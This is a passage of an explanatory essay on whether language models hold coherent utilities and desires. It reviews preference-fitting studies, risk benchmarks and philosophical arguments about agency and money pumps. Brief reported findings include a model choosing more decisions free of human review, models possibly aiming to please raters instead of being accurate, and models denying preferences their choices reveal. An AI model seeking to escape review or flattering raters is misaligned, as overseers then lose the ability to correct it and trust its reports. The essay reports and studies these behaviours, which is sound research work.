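Developers then train the model further, often by reward. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the answers they prefer higher. If two answers score r₁ and r₂, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)), so a lead of 2 points corresponds to about 88%. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely. Rewards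 can also come from automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests.

In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the language model is the policy. As with other policy-based agents, the training method does not require the finished model to contain an estimate of value.

A language model may not want the reward used in its training, if it wants anything. Suppose raters reward polite and accurate answers. Like the robots that drove to the dock and to the lamp, different models could earn the same scores: one might aim at accuracy, another might aim to please raters, and a third might merely continue the text as a helpful expert would. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore warn against treating a reward model's scores as the language model's own values, and look for those values in the model's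 choices instead.

### An exam in decision theory

Earlier tests mostly measured whether models could solve decision problems. In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) listed 64 "elements of rationality", from arithmetic and Bayes' rule to ignoring sunk costs and finding equilibria in games. They used GPT-4 Turbo to generate 24,500 multiple-choice questions covering 49 of these elements. They checked a tenth of the questions and accepted 98.5% of those. Of the 14 models they tested, those with fewer than 40 billion parameters couldn't reliably do better than guessing. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with excellent results up to the fifth of 13 grades of difficulty, but from the ninth grade on it did no better than chance.

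Those scores are only of historical interest now. A more lasting limitation of the design is that the researchers decide the right answers. They base these on von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and in some cases where the axioms leave the answer open, they assume that utility rises in proportion to money. A model that passes can apply decision theory to utilities that somebody else has supplied, but it might have no preferences of its own. A model with definite preferences could also fail because it is bad at arithmetic.

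### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues asked for preferences directly. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of outcomes and made them answer "A" or "B". Because a model doesn't always give the same answer, the researchers represented each outcome's utility by a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

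P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the standardised gap into a probability. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the means and variances to some of a model's choices and checked how well they predicted the others.

The predictions improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Larger models' utilities for gambles were also closer to the average utility of the possible results, even when the question gave no probabilities. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from a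 museum to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

No developer would have chosen some of the fitted values. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although a model may deny such a preference when asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

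### Answers that depend on the question

One objection is that a model's answers depend on the order of the options and the wording of the question. Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and combine the results, which prevents a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a preference. But a model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time, and the method would record it as indifferent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports tests of 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards. Changing the scenario around the choice shifted some models' answers by more than 20 percentage points but hardly affected other models.

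Some of these shifts are reasonable. In *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), large models ranked films in much the same order when the researchers reworded a question about quality, with correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. When they asked instead which film to recommend to a general audience, the correlation fell to about 0.3. A human critic might also answer those two questions differently.

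Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, found a kind of inconsistency that is harder to excuse. They produced seven versions of each of 100 of Mazeika's outcomes, ordered from least to most choiceworthy. The versions might range, for example, from a slightly freer press to a completely free one. They then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. As the versions improve, a coherent model should never become less likely to choose them over the same alternative. Across 16 model set-ups, this held for only 59.5% of the series of comparisons on average. Yet when the models chose directly between two versions of the same outcome, they picked the better one 97% of the time.

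The 59.5% is a rough measure. A series fails if the model's choices dip even slightly once, though a steadily rising curve still fitted the results very well. A completely flat series also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on scored highest, at 80%, but its curves were notably flat, so its score may partly reflect indifference to the improvements.

Ajayi and colleagues also found that larger models weren't reliably more coherent. The standard version of GPT-5.4 passed 41% of the time, compared with 54% for the smaller "mini" version. Letting the models reason before answering raised these figures to 59% and 74%, though it lowered the score of another model, GLM-4.5, from 80% to 71%. A version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text scored 10%, which suggests that later training makes choices much more orderly. But the researchers had to score that version by the probabilities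 it gave to each answer, which can reveal small dips that a count of 20 answers would hide.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) used seven open models to test whether noise explains the inconsistencies, as a defender of fitted utilities could argue. If a model has a single utility for each item and adds the same kind of independent noise to every comparison, its choices must obey a rule. For example, if it chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke the rule more than such noise could explain, even with the wording and order held fixed. In dilemmas about a runaway car, one model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

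Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and draws on different ones at different times. Suppose it uses each of these rankings a third of the time:

- A, B, C
- B, C, A
- C, A, B

A model that switches between several rankings of the same options can choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time, even though each ranking is consistent. A model might acquire several rankings by learning from millions of authors, and then from many raters, who disagree about values. Allowing for several rankings often improved predictions of the models' choices, but mixed values can be only part of the explanation. The models were also inconsistent about which of two cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life, which differences in values can't explain. And for one model, Gemma 4 31B, a single ranking described the moral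 choices best, yet those choices were still inconsistent.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026) tested five models on 12 sets of moral choices each. Of the 60 sets of answers, 36 fitted a single ranking of moral principles, but the model chose the higher-ranked principle at least 90% of the time in only eight of those. No model's answers fitted a ranking in all 12 sets, though GPT-5.2's did in ten.

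### Calculation and caution in recent models

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent results on risk, also from November 2026. In its basic test, a model chooses between a gamble with an even chance of 20 game points, called tokens, or nothing, and a guaranteed amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The amount at which the model switches from the gamble to the guarantee measures its attitude to risk. A switching point of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral, because the gamble is worth 10 tokens on average and the guaranteed amounts are whole numbers.

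OpenAI's models have moved towards that point, from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6. Changes in wording and order barely affected GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the guaranteed amounts together or one at a time. (The text of the paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the figures measure variation, so it was the least stable of the four.)

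Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are more stable because they calculate expected values, and multiplying 0.5 by 20 gives the same answer however the question is worded. In support, they found that earlier models were closer to risk-neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the amounts at once, both of which make the calculation easier. The models also differ in how they respond to who receives the tokens.

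| Model | Switching point for its own tokens | For a human's tokens | For another AI's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

GPT-5.6 Sol is not necessarily the best expected utility maximiser of the three. In another test, a model chooses between two frameworks for its own oversight. One lets it make a guaranteed number of decisions out of every 100 without human review. The other gives an even chance of 80 or 10, which averages 45. GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 because 45 is more. Opus 5 accepted a guaranteed 14, and wrote that it doesn't value independent decisions for their own sake and that oversight catches its errors. If that is an accurate report of what it values, taking the 14 could maximise its expected utility. GPT-5.6 Sol treated the number in the question as the utility,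 much as R-Max uses whatever rewards are in its table. However, Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a model's explanation may not be the real cause of its choice.

GPT-5.6 Sol's calculation also changed with the amount of money at stake. The model was risk-neutral about a gamble worth $10 on average, but it would take a guaranteed amount about 8% below the average instead of a gamble worth $10 million.

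Models' probabilities are also only partly coherent. According to *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. But when its probability should have moved in a particular direction as some quantity increased, it moved the wrong way in 29% of comparisons.

### Preferences without motivation

On the mentalistic reading, a desire should help produce actions, not just answers to questions about preferences. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven models. They first fitted utilities as Mazeika and colleagues had, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked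 high in some cases and low in others. Other language models judged the entries without knowing which outcome was on offer.

Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Entries written after an instruction to make a strong effort won 77% of the time, so the models could have done better. When winning would fund something harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of the time against entries written with no outcome on offer, so the models were not simply ignoring the prize.

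A person might say she cares about a charity but work no harder when her work would benefit it, because she doubts that the sponsor will pay. Similarly, the models may have treated the competition as fiction, although the harmful prizes did affect them. The result is still a problem for anyone who infers desires from fitted utilities alone. It is less of a problem for the behaviouristic reading, on which utilities only summarise choices, but the summary of one set of choices failed to predict what the same models did elsewhere.

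### Whether language agents have beliefs and desires

The philosophical case for attributing beliefs and desires to these systems is strongest for language agents, which combine a language model with a program that lets it observe, remember and plan. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that such agents have both on most leading theories of belief and desire.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town whose residents are language agents. Each resident has a written backstory and a file of memories. The program adds what the resident observes to the file, picks out the relevant memories, and has the language model plan the resident's day. One resident started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. She invited the others and asked what they would like to do there, and their suggestions shaped the party.

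On dispositional theories, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if your beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy your desires if it were true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the resident's beliefs with sentences in her memory file and her desires with the goals written there, because these sentences guide her actions in the way these theories require. On interpretationist theories, which Davidson and Dennett held, a system has beliefs and desires if they make good sense of its behaviour. The resident's many conversations would be hard to explain without mentioning the party.

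A language agent also passes the test that the Q-learner failed, because it keeps what it takes to be true separate from what it is trying to achieve, and either can change without retraining. If an engineer changed the sentence about when the party starts, the resident could tell her guests the new time. If the engineer deleted her goal, she could use the same information about her neighbours for something else.

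But on these theories language isn't doing much of the work. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that on some dispositional views, even a simple reinforcement learning agent could have beliefs if it responded to changes in its environment in ways that promoted its goals. Anyone who finds that too generous will want a stricter theory, and the stricter theories are less favourable to language agents:

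- Eric Schwitzgebel holds that belief partly consists in dispositions to have conscious experiences. A language agent without consciousness would then be at best a borderline believer.
- On the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case. If language agents can't feel pleasure, they have no desires.
- Schroeder's theory ties desire to reward-based learning. A language model whose connections stay fixed after training no longer learns from reward in this way, however many goals its memory file contains.

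Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply to the first two that most theories don't require consciousness for belief or desire. If intelligent aliens arrived, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs before we knew whether they were conscious.

Another doubt is whether the network itself has the beliefs and desires. Some researchers regard a language model as a player of many characters. If the engineer replaced the party-giver's backstory with a hermit's, the same network would plan a quiet day alone. One reply is that the beliefs and desires belong to the whole agent, including its file, and not to the network. That is reasonable for Smallville, but it doesn't help with the models that Mazeika and colleagues studied, which have no such file.

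For such a model, researchers would have to look for attitudes in the network's activity. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability, and describes an ideal version that would keep a running log of what a system believes, wants and intends. This is harder than finding concepts, because evidence that a network represents Paris doesn't show whether it believes something about Paris or is only imagining it. Mazeika and colleagues took a small step toward identifying desires by training a linear formula to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activity as it read the description. In larger models, the formula predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. As with the decoded beliefs of the bandit networks, this shows that the activity contains the relevant information. To show that this information works as a desire, researchers would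 have to change the activity and test whether the model's choices and efforts changed to match, as Bush and colleagues did with the Sokoban agent's plans.

### Whether exploitation will make agents coherent

Even if present models are only partly coherent, some people expect more capable ones to become expected utility maximisers. Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed an influential argument for this. They argued that an agent that breaks the axioms of expected utility theory will accept a series of trades that is certain to leave it worse off, and that capable agents won't let themselves be exploited. They concluded that capable agents will obey the axioms and so, by a representation theorem, will act as though they were maximising expected utility.

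An agent that prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea can lose money by trading. If it has juice, it will pay a penny to swap it for coffee, another to swap the coffee for tea, and a third to swap the tea for juice. It ends up with the juice it started with and three pence less. An agent can also lose money if its probabilities are incoherent. If it gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain, it will pay 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it rains and 60p for a bet that returns £1 if it doesn't, so it loses 20p either way. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites work in which researchers exploited language models in both ways.

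The first step of the argument fails for the continuity axiom. An agent that would never risk a crash to save time breaks this axiom, and will pay a penny to remove even the smallest risk of one. Paying may be unwise, but the agent gets something it wants for the penny, so it isn't certain to lose.

An agent with incomplete preferences can make trades that leave it worse off. For example, it might prefer breakfast with a biscuit to the same breakfast without one, but be unable to rank either against the earlier walk on the beach. If it starts with the biscuit breakfast, it may swap that for the walk, then swap the walk for the plain breakfast, losing the biscuit and gaining nothing. This seems to give a capable agent a reason to complete its preferences.

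The agent can avoid the loss more simply, by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already given up. It then refuses the second swap. Its preferences are still incomplete, and its choices needn't fit any utility function over the three options. For example, if it starts with the walk each day, it might swap it for the plain breakfast on Monday and refuse to swap it for the breakfast with the biscuit on Tuesday. It loses nothing on either day. But to fit both choices, the plain breakfast would have to be at least as good as the walk, and the walk at least as good as the breakfast with the biscuit, which contradicts the agent's one clear preference, for the breakfast with the biscuit over the plain one.

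A behaviourist could reply that any agent that always does something has complete preferences. But what this agent does depends on what it has given up, so the theorist would have to include that history in the description of the options. The rule also requires memory. A language agent with a file of past trades could follow it, but a model that starts every conversation afresh could lose its biscuit through trades in two separate conversations.

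Experiments can easily miss incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) notes that researchers who collect choices from people or language models often force a decision between options the chooser can't compare. Mazeika and colleagues allowed only "A" or "B" as answers, and took more decisive choices as a sign that preferences were more complete. A model that consistently chose one option might have preferred it, or might have had no preference but a consistent way of answering.

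The second step of the argument is also doubtful, because avoiding every possible exploitation has drawbacks and may bring little benefit. To exploit the tea drinker, someone has to know its preferences, want to exploit it and have the drinks. Fraudsters mostly cheat people by giving them false information, and coherent preferences don't protect against that. Making every choice consistent with every other also takes a great deal of computation, which developers could use to improve the agent in other ways. Companies survive in competitive markets even though boards that decide by majority vote can end up with cyclic preferences, much like a model with three rankings.

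We don't learn much from the conclusion either, unless we know something about the agent's utilities. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, as we saw with the motionless stone. Even the tea drinker maximises utility if it values coffee most at noon, tea most at one o'clock and juice most at two.

These objections leave intact a weaker claim, that training for competence will tend to remove inconsistencies that hurt the agent's performance in situations it often meets. In a study Andrews cites, researchers rewarded models for accurate forecasts, and the models' probabilities became harder to exploit even though the researchers hadn't trained them for consistency. Developers could also train for coherence directly. Andrews proposes penalising a model by the size of the sure loss that its stated probabilities allow, which developers can calculate without knowing which events happened.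 Andrews stresses that a model could pass every such test and still have terrible goals.

### Unity of purpose

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that whether an agent must be coherent depends on how one attributes goals. Instrumentalists, such as followers of Dennett, attribute a goal when it makes sense of a pattern of behaviour. Their accounts require some coherence because they can't attribute goals to a system whose actions form no pattern. Realists attribute a goal when the system contains an internal state that really represents it. A system can meet that condition while having many such states that work against each other.

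Shea thinks that realists should therefore also require coherence. His example is a person at a buffet who wants both to eat and to keep her friends' respect. If she gave up food for respect at one moment and respect for food at the next, she would undermine both goals, however well she calculated each step. She needs a fairly stable way of weighing the goals against each other. Shea adds that this need grows as agents become more sophisticated, because an agent with more goals and more ways of pursuing them has more opportunities to undermine its own goals.

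Chawla's hypothesis shows how this could happen in a language model. Suppose a model contains several consistent rankings and researchers find each of them in its activity. A realist could then say that the model has several real sets of preferences. But if a different ranking guided each step of a long task, the model might book the cheapest hotel to save money and then pay for a taxi across the city to save time. A memory file or a lasting plan could prevent such conflicts by keeping later steps consistent with the trade-offs made in earlier ones.

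Shea uses "coherence" loosely and points out that people are often substantially incoherent. He treats coherence as a matter of degree, so an agent with better ways of keeping its goals consistent is more of an agent. Coherence in this sense requires much less than the axioms of expected utility theory do. The agent that can't compare a walk with a breakfast, but never accepts an option worse than one it has given up, violates the completeness axiom without undermining its own goals.
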